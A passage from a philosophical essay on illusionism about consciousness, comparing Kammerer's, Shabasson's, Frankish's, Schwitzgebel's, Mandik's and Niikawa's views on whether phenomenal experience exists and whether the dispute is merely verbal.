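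It would also explain why feels seem ineffable. Unicorns and leprechauns don't exist either, but people can say how they differ because they have some idea of what each is like. People have no such idea of a red feel or a green feel but are convinced that they do, so they conclude that feels can't be put into words.

Shabasson has an original explanation of why feels seem non-physical. Shabasson argues that people resist identifying a feel with anything, physical or not, because they have no conception of a feel for any candidate to match. Suppose a dualist proposed that the red feel is one non-physical property and the green feel is another. We could imagine the two feels swapped, or a being that had both properties and felt nothing, just as easily as with physical properties. This is a good objection to dualists who hope to explain feels by something else, but many dualists treat feels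 as basic and don't try to explain them.

The theory relies heavily on the justification constraint. Shabasson discusses a weaker principle from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, that nobody can believe something while believing that the belief is unjustified. People could satisfy that principle by never thinking about justification, and would then have no need to infer a red feel.

Ordinary beliefs are a further problem for Shabasson's theory. People who judge that they believe Canberra is in Australia can't introspect the process behind that judgement, yet they feel sure of it and presumably think they have a reason for it. The theory therefore seems to predict that the belief will come with a mysterious feel of its own, but hardly anyone reports one. Shabasson could reply that people tell their beliefs apart by what the beliefs are about. Kammerer's theory handles beliefs better, because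 in the naive theory judging is something a person does, and so not an experience.

Shabasson explains why people resist illusionism by comparing it with the film *The Matrix*, whose characters live in a simulated world without knowing it. Viewers think it extremely improbable that they are in the same position, but they can imagine it. Denying the red feel, by contrast, looks to them like a contradiction, because the feel follows from premises they treat as certain. Illusionists also give people nothing to imagine instead. Someone who learns that the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure are equal can picture them that way, but nobody can picture a tomato looking red without a red feel.

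The point about having nothing to imagine is persuasive even without the rest of the theory. The other point depends on the infallibility intuition, which is close to what the theory was meant to explain. Kammerer's examples don't refute Shabasson's account of that intuition, though the account remains speculative. Shabasson, like Pereboom, traces the intuition to the lack of a check, so the golden detector may seem to count against both. But Shabasson adds that people aren't even disposed to check their introspection, whereas scientists with a strange detector would soon check it for faults.

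### False representations and incomplete ones

Both theories leave open exactly where people go wrong. Kammerer approaches this question by dividing illusions into rich and sparse ones. The Müller-Lyer illusion is rich, because the visual system represents the lines falsely and keeps doing so whatever the viewer learns. His example of a sparse illusion is a stage trick that the philosopher David Armstrong described in 1968. A woman stands against a dark background with a black cloth over her head. The audience can't see her head, and some conclude that she doesn't have one. Their perception is accurate but incomplete, and anyone who knows the trick can avoid the false conclusion.

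An illusion of consciousness would be easier to explain if it only left out detail, since that could save the brain effort. It is less clear why evolution would produce a representation that is simply false. It is also hard to see how a brain could represent a property that exists nowhere. People can think of a golden mountain because gold and mountains are real, but illusionists believe that neither phenomenal properties nor their ingredients exist.

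Kammerer nevertheless thinks the illusion must be rich. If it were sparse, it should fade once people learned that introspection leaves things out. Adults readily accept that a computer icon stands for something much more complicated, or that a baby's cuteness is its tendency to make people want to cuddle it. But many philosophers who know a lot about the brain are still dualists. Even Kammerer, a convinced physicalist, finds it extremely hard to think of his own stream of experience as physical.

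This argument has two weaknesses. A prism can show people that white light is a mixture, but no experiment shows them that experience differs from how it seems, so dualists may remain unconvinced because they think the question is open. Díaz's first two studies also suggest that the reluctance Kammerer describes isn't universal.

The accounts place the mistake in different parts of the mind:

| Account | What introspection provides | What the mistake is |
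|---|---|---|
| Graziano, as Kammerer reads him | An accurate but incomplete model of attention | Concluding that awareness has no hidden parts |
| Pereboom | A false representation of a quality | The representation itself |
| Kammerer | A judgement that uses the naive concept of experience | Applying a concept that nothing fits |
| Shabasson | A usually correct classification of a sensory state | Inferring a further property to justify it |

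Graziano told Kammerer that he preferred the sparse reading, although Graziano's 2024 claim that the schema depicts an essence sounds closer to a rich illusion. Kammerer classed an early draft of Shabasson's theory as sparse too. Shabasson replies that the inference is unconscious and persists whatever a person believes, which makes the illusion rich by Kammerer's standard.

If the illusion is sparse, introspection describes experience accurately but incompletely. People go wrong only in concluding that there is nothing more to experience, and they could avoid this mistake with care. A physicalist realist can accept this and may reasonably ask why a state that introspection describes accurately shouldn't count as phenomenal. Strong illusionists therefore have good reason to hold that the illusion is rich. But they must then accept that no argument will dispel it, and that experience would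 still seem to have felt qualities to someone completely convinced of illusionism.

### Hard to doubt because it is there

Kammerer and Shabasson both argue that a few assumptions about the mind would lead a creature to believe in felt qualities. A computer program can help check whether such a conclusion follows from the assumptions or needs a further step that nobody had noticed. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a software agent that implements parts of such illusionist accounts and derives conclusions about its own colours. A program like this can't show that human brains make the same assumptions. If it derived the sentence "my colours are ineffable", that wouldn't show that it was puzzled by its colours or felt anything.

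Realists have a much shorter explanation, that experience is hard to doubt because it is there. Kammerer describes a typical reaction: "How could it be an illusion, as it is right here?" The realist explanation is attractive because it requires no naive theory of perception and no unconscious inference.

Realists need more than the existence of experience to explain why it is hard to doubt. Your hands exist too, and you can imagine being wrong about them. Realists have to add that people are aware of experience in a way that leaves no room for error, which acquaintance is supposed to provide. With that addition, they can explain the difficulty well. If being in pain and seeming to be in pain are the same thing, then anyone who imagines seeming to be in pain has already imagined being in pain.

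The realist's explanation is surprisingly close to Kammerer's. Both hold that people's ordinary idea of an apparent pain includes a real pain, but the realist thinks this idea is correct, while Kammerer thinks it comes from a false theory. Kammerer acknowledges that his account of the concepts does not by itself favor either view. A realist could even accept that people think in terms of resemblance, and add that they are right about experience for a different reason.

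The most important implication of Kammerer's theory is that people's inability to imagine lacking phenomenal properties is no evidence that they have them, because a mind without those properties would be just as unable to imagine lacking them. Shabasson's theory has the same implication, but neither theory has direct experimental support.

Illusionists can predict that their view will be unpopular, but this does little to support it without independent evidence for the mechanism that is supposed to make people resist it. Someone who claimed that nothing has ever moved could likewise add that evolution has made human brains find the claim absurd. Kammerer has some independent evidence, because many researchers already think that people understand their own minds with the capacities they use to understand others. But his explanation also requires the principle of resemblance, which those researchers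 needn't accept.

The realist's explanation would face a serious problem if people found it equally hard to doubt experiences they weren't having. H.S., the blind woman who insisted her sensations were visual, may be an example if Macpherson is right about her. But being convinced of something is different from being unable to imagine it is false, and H.S.'s brain damage may have affected her reasoning.

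A better test of Kammerer's theory would involve people who have great difficulty grasping that others can misperceive the world. If people introspect with the capacities they use to understand others, this group should also have an unusual idea of their own experience. They might not find illusionism contradictory, even if they thought it false. If they found it as unimaginable as everyone else does, that would count against the theory and make the realist's explanation more plausible.

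## A definition of experience by examples alone

Some realists find illusionism absurd for a simpler reason than those Kammerer and Shabasson suggest. These realists don't recognise the private, ineffable thing that illusionists accuse them of believing in. They are happy to give up privacy and ineffability, as Dennett urged, and to use "qualia" for whatever is left, though illusionists doubt that anything is left.

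In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel reads Frankish as posing a dilemma for realists. If they define phenomenal consciousness as something non-physical or infallibly known, it probably doesn't exist. If they define it as something like a disposition to make certain judgements, it exists, but they have changed the subject. Schwitzgebel wants a definition that avoids both results.

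### Furniture, headaches and fingernails

Schwitzgebel thinks the usual kinds of definition won't work. Defining phenomenal consciousness by its component parts, as one might define a rectangle, begs the question against researchers who deny that it has any. Defining it by what it does, as one might define a heart, runs into disagreement about what it does. A synonym such as "qualia" faces Frankish's dilemma too.

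He therefore defines it by example. You can teach someone the word "furniture" by saying that tables, chairs and lamps are furniture, and that doors, sinks and toys are not. They will then probably count a dresser as furniture but not a ballpoint pen, although neither of you could say exactly what furniture is.

Hardly anybody would dispute his examples of phenomenal consciousness. If you press the heels of your palms against your closed eyes for several seconds, you will probably see a swarm of bright colours. If you imagine the tune of "Happy Birthday", you will probably hear it in your head. He adds the fear that follows a near-accident on the road, a craving for dessert, and the dread of a monster in a dream. His negative examples include the growth of your fingernails and the absorption of fat in your intestines, but some are mental. For example, you are disposed to answer "twenty-four"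 if asked for six times four, but you probably had no experience of that disposition until now.

Phenomenal consciousness is then "the most folk psychologically obvious thing or feature" that the examples have and the counterexamples lack. This definition works only if people naturally settle on the same feature. If Schwitzgebel taught his eight-year-old daughter the word "rectangle" by drawing rectangles on the left of an envelope and other shapes on the right, she could in principle decide that it meant "rectangular thing on the left", but he is confident that she wouldn't. Readers could similarly decide that he means being conscious within 30 miles of the Earth's surface, and he asks them to avoid such contrived interpretations.

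He leaves out disputed cases, such as whether people feel their shoes all day without attending to them, or whether a snail feels a touch on its eyestalk. He wants people to be able to wonder about these cases, and about whether experience is functional. A definition that settled such questions at once would fail what he calls the "wonderfulness condition". The wondering needn't last, though. Someone can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the horizontal axis, then rewrite the formula as (x − 1)² + 1 and see that y is never less than 1, so the curve never crosses it. Likewise, someone might wonder whether experience is functional and later discover that it couldn't be anything else.

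Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, distinguish "inscrutable" concepts of consciousness, which rule out an informative explanation in other terms, from "scrutable" ones, which allow it. Schwitzgebel's concept is scrutable, since he leaves room for such an explanation without promising one. He guesses that experiences in general are not private, ineffable or intrinsic. His realism requires only that the examples share an important feature.

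### A target both sides can accept

Frankish replied that Schwitzgebel had picked out the right thing to study, but that illusionists believe in it too. They agree that headaches, dreams and sudden fears have something in common that fingernail growth lacks. In Frankish's view, these states have introspectible properties that dispose people to judge, falsely, that the states have phenomenal properties.

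Frankish denies the existence of a more substantial property. He thinks people form the idea of it by playing a "phenomenality language game", in which they attend to the smell of coffee, ask where the colour of an after-image is, imagine zombies, and hear that science has shown colours to be "in" us. Schwitzgebel's definition leaves this supposed property out, so it can't show that it exists. But Frankish thinks Schwitzgebel has done something perhaps more important by describing, in terms both sides can accept, what a theory of consciousness must explain.

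Schwitzgebel had already objected to defining consciousness by the disposition to make such judgements. He can wonder whether a snail is conscious even though it presumably makes no judgements about its experience, but this definition would immediately rule out that possibility. This is a good objection to a definition, but it has less force if Frankish is proposing a discovery about what the examples share, because Schwitzgebel accepts that scientists might discover a functional feature common to all of them.

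The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that pointing to examples is enough for realism. People learn words for experiences from examples, so if the examples have something physical in common, the words refer to it. Frankish answers that a word learned by pointing may also carry a description. For example, people learned "shooting star" by pointing to real streaks of light in the night sky, but the term also describes the streaks as stars, when they come from bits of rock and dust burning up in the atmosphere.

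Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, takes a harder line than Frankish. He says strong illusionists face a dilemma. Loaded definitions of consciousness make illusionism attractive but may misrepresent what realists believe, while innocent definitions seem to leave illusionists with nothing worth denying. Kammerer recommends using the innocent definitions. He argues that they give people the same concept realists have in mind, and that this concept is "explicitly innocent but implicitly loaded", so illusionists can deny that anything fits it without misrepresenting realists.

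A concept taught through examples can carry an assumption that nobody states. A parent can teach a child what "at the same time" means by pointing to two clocks striking together or two runners crossing a line together. Neither says that events simultaneous for one observer must be simultaneous for everyone, yet people assumed this until Einstein showed in 1905 that it was false. The ordinary concept of experience might contain a similar hidden assumption, perhaps that experience is more than a functional state.

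However, physicists kept the word "simultaneity" and concluded that it depends on the observer, not that no two events ever happen at the same time. So a false assumption hidden in a concept isn't enough to show that nothing fits the concept. Kammerer warns illusionists against changing the meaning of their terms so that they can keep calling themselves realists. To show that dropping the assumption would change the meaning, he needs it to be more central to the concept of experience than the assumption Einstein rejected was to the concept of simultaneity.

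### Classic, diet and zero qualia

In *Quining diet qualia*, Frankish (2012) had earlier challenged physicalists who believe in qualia but not in their traditional features. He distinguishes three concepts of qualia. Classic qualia are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective. Diet qualia are supposed to be the same felt qualities without commitment to those features. Zero qualia are only dispositions to judge that experiences have classic qualia. Frankish argues that the concept of diet qualia has no content of its own, because nothing phenomenal remains once the classic features are removed.

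Suppose a physicalist says that looking at a tomato has a reddish feel, but not a private, ineffable or intrinsic one. Frankish can ask what "feel" means here. If it means only that the person is disposed to judge that their experience has such a quality, the physicalist believes in zero qualia and agrees with the illusionist. If it means a quality left over after a full account of the person's judgements and reactions, the hard problem returns, because someone must explain how a brain produces that quality.

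The dilemma is harder to escape than it looks, because people asked to describe the feel usually either describe its effects or say that words fail them. But seeing a red tomato does more than dispose a person to make judgements about the experience. The visual state also represents the tomato as closer in colour to an orange than to a lime, and it helps the person find ripe fruit in a bush. The dilemma seems to leave out the option of identifying the reddish feel with some property of this sort, which a physicalist can accept and which an animal could have without making any judgements about its own mind.

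Frankish would presumably ask why that property should feel like anything. The physicalist can answer that the property and the feel are the same thing, as water and H₂O are. That answer is consistent, but the physicalist still has to explain why the question seems to make sense.

### One state and two ways of thinking about it

Many physicalists use the phenomenal concept strategy to explain why experience seems to be something more than brain activity. On this account, people can think about a headache in two ways. A neuroscientist can describe it as a certain pattern of brain activity, while the sufferer can attend to it and think of it as "this". *Reducing the Phenomenal*, a post on the Brains blog, describes a "conceptual disconnect" between two such ways of thinking about the same content. No amount of reasoning about the brain will lead the sufferer to the thought "so it is *this*",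 so it will always seem possible to have the brain activity without the headache. But that would be a fact about the two concepts, and wouldn't show that the headache was anything more than brain activity.

People also have two concepts of Venus, but the comparison is imperfect. Tartaglia (2016) points out in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* that the concept of Phosphorus, the ancient name for Venus as the morning star, includes the information that the planet appears in the morning. According to the strategy, though, the concept of a reddish feel picks out a state without describing it, so it can't describe the state as non-physical.

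The strategy thus lets a physicalist accept that people are wrong about the nature of experience without denying that they have it. The headache and its feel are real, and the sufferer's concept refers to both. People go wrong only when they infer that there are two things because they have two concepts. This physicalist accepts the conclusion of the misclassification argument but rejects strong illusionism. In Kammerer's terms, the illusion is sparse rather than rich. The existence of these concepts is not evidence for physicalism, however, since Papineau notes that dualists also believe in them and take them to refer to non-material properties.

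Tartaglia doubts that the concepts are so empty. People who attend to a pain take themselves to be thinking of something qualitative and subjective, rather than something unknown. If the concept describes its object as qualitative and subjective, and the object is a brain state, people are misconceiving that state "beyond all recognition". Frankish endorses this argument, which turns the strategy into a form of illusionism.

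Frankish has two further objections to the version that Balog defends in *Illusionism's discontent*. Balog thinks that when people attend to an experience, their concept of it partly consists of the experience itself. Frankish asks us to imagine a concept that works the same way but refers to a belief, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia. This concept would be just as direct and just as disconnected from neuroscience, yet people might have no trouble accepting that the belief was physical. The disconnect therefore explains at most why a state *could* be non-physical for all anyone can tell. It doesn't explain why people find it so hard to see how pain could be physical.

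Balog's own yogis support Frankish here, since they have similar concepts of their brain states but see no hard problem. Frankish's other objection starts from Balog's belief that experiences have their felt character even when nobody is thinking about them. If people are aware of that character without using special concepts, the concepts can't explain away what is puzzling about it.

These objections show that the strategy is incomplete, but it could still be part of the right account. A physicalist can add one of the mechanisms illusionists have proposed, such as Graziano's simplified model of attention or Schwarz's sensor propositions, to explain why pain seems non-physical and a belief about Canberra doesn't. The physicalist realist is then hard to distinguish from the illusionist, since both say that a functional state exists and that the same mechanism makes it seem to be something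 more.

### Declining to answer

The philosopher Pete Mandik thinks neither realists nor illusionists should have entered the argument. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism* (2016), he complains that philosophers explain "phenomenal" by "qualitative", "qualitative" by "feely", and "feely" by "what-it's-like", without ever explaining any of them in ordinary words. Pop stars sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love, but they show no sign of attributing a special kind of property to their mental states. A realist can at least try to point inwards and say "that". Illusionists can't, because they believe there is nothing of the kind to point to. They could say they mean whatever realists are talking about, but different realists may be talking about different things.

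Mandik separates this from the problem of how the brain could represent qualities that don't exist. We can say that a picture represents a cow without having a theory of how it does so. Similarly, he wants illusionists to say what "phenomenal properties" are supposed to be before they try to explain how the brain represents them. Until someone does, he recommends qualia quietism, the view that the term has too little content for it to be informative to affirm or deny that qualia exist. According to Closer to Truth, he restated the view in 2025, stressing that the circle of terms is a problem for everyone, not just illusionists.

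Mandik also doubts that there is an illusion. Illusionists sometimes use ordinary words to describe phenomenal properties, calling them anomalous or magical. But when Mandik sees something green, his experience doesn't seem to him to break any laws of nature, and he doubts that it seems so to people who have read no philosophy. The Müller-Lyer figure reliably fools people, whereas a belief that only some philosophers hold is more like the belief that 1 is a prime number, which is false and fairly common but isn't an illusion.

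Frankish concedes that introspection alone doesn't make people judge their experiences to be magical. They must also have learned the language game, though he thinks many people have, and that children invent some of its moves themselves. He compares this to the Monty Hall problem, which Mandik himself offers as an example of a cognitive illusion. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, and most people wrongly think the contestant gains nothing by switching to the remaining door. Nobody could make this mistake without some idea of probability. The comparison is fair, but Díaz's surveys suggest that people are puzzled by pain much less reliably than they get the Monty Hall problem wrong.

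Clark answers the complaint about circularity by noting that dictionaries define "quality" without making any deep metaphysical claims. Schwitzgebel's examples answer it more fully, because they explain what he means without using a synonym. Mandik can reply that they explain only "conscious experience", an expression he already accepts. His quietism is therefore much more persuasive about the leftover quality that Frankish denies than about experience in general. It is also hard to maintain. Frankish compares it to a sketch in which Bob Newhart plays a psychiatrist whose only advice to a patient is "Stop it!" People who find the hard problem compelling want to know why they do, and an answer has to describe what they are inclined to believe.

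### Whether the disagreement is only about words

Suppose that a woman has a toothache. The functionalist realist says that she has a quale, which is a functional state. The strong illusionist says that she has a functional state but no quale. Mandik says that she has a functional state and neither affirms nor denies that she has a quale. They don't disagree about her tooth, her nerves or her treatment, so the realist and the illusionist may disagree mainly about how to use the word "quale". In a footnote to his reply to Dung, Kammerer says that every plausible physicalist theory must include some illusionism, and that Graziano's and Pereboom's theories include enough to make the difference between weak and strong illusionism merely verbal.

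Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, gives the most systematic case that the dispute is about words. Niikawa starts from the ordinary idea that a state is phenomenally conscious if a person feels some way in virtue of being in it. A headache qualifies, but losing a hair doesn't. Niikawa then considers what philosophers might add to this definition and asks, for each addition, whether anyone could reasonably doubt that consciousness so defined exists.

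| Added to "there is some way the person feels" | Open to reasonable doubt? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| The person can pick the feeling out by attending to it | No |
| The feeling includes colours, tastes and smells | No |
| The feeling *seems* different from anything physical or functional | No |
| The feeling *is* different from anything physical or functional | Yes |
| The feeling is ineffable, intrinsic or radically private | Yes |
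| Anyone who seems to feel something does feel something | Only if the definition also includes one of the two additions above |

The table contains no definition under which realists find the existence of consciousness impossible to doubt and illusionists still doubt it, unless the two sides have first disagreed about what else the definition should include. Niikawa concludes that they are using the term differently, and that the real issue is whether to define phenomenal consciousness as something non-physical and non-functional. Niikawa doesn't think this makes the issue trivial. Philosophers introduced the term partly through the zombie and Mary thought experiments, which favours defining it that way, whereas the ordinary idea of consciousness favours the innocent definition.

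The survey explains well why each side so often thinks the other is missing the point, but it describes what strong illusionists believe less well. Niikawa quotes Frankish's denial that experiences have phenomenal properties, "whether physical or non-physical". If Frankish had simply defined such properties as non-physical, he would have had no reason to deny the physical ones as well. Frankish and Kammerer think that realists who use the innocent definition still have the loaded idea in mind. Niikawa's method can't easily test this because it compares the conditions philosophers write down, which wouldn't include a hidden assumption like the one about simultaneity.

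Another difference doesn't depend on anyone's definition. Frankish suggests that the concept of a particular feel may pick out a jumble of physical properties that have nothing in common except that they trigger the concept. He compares them to the objects that look like a Penrose triangle from the right angle, which are united only by the illusion they produce. If pains were like this, a realist would have little to identify with the painful feel, and Schwitzgebel's requirement that his examples aren't a hodgepodge might not be met. Similarly, people would have had less reason to keep saying that shooting stars exist if the streaks had turned out to be a mixture of meteors, fireflies and chimney sparks.

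Neuroscientists might instead find that Schwitzgebel's examples share one kind of process, that his counterexamples lack it, and that colours which look alike correspond to similar versions of it. A functionalist could then reasonably say that these processes were the qualia people had always talked about but misunderstood. If a strong illusionist accepted all of this and still denied that there were qualia, the two would disagree only about the word "qualia".
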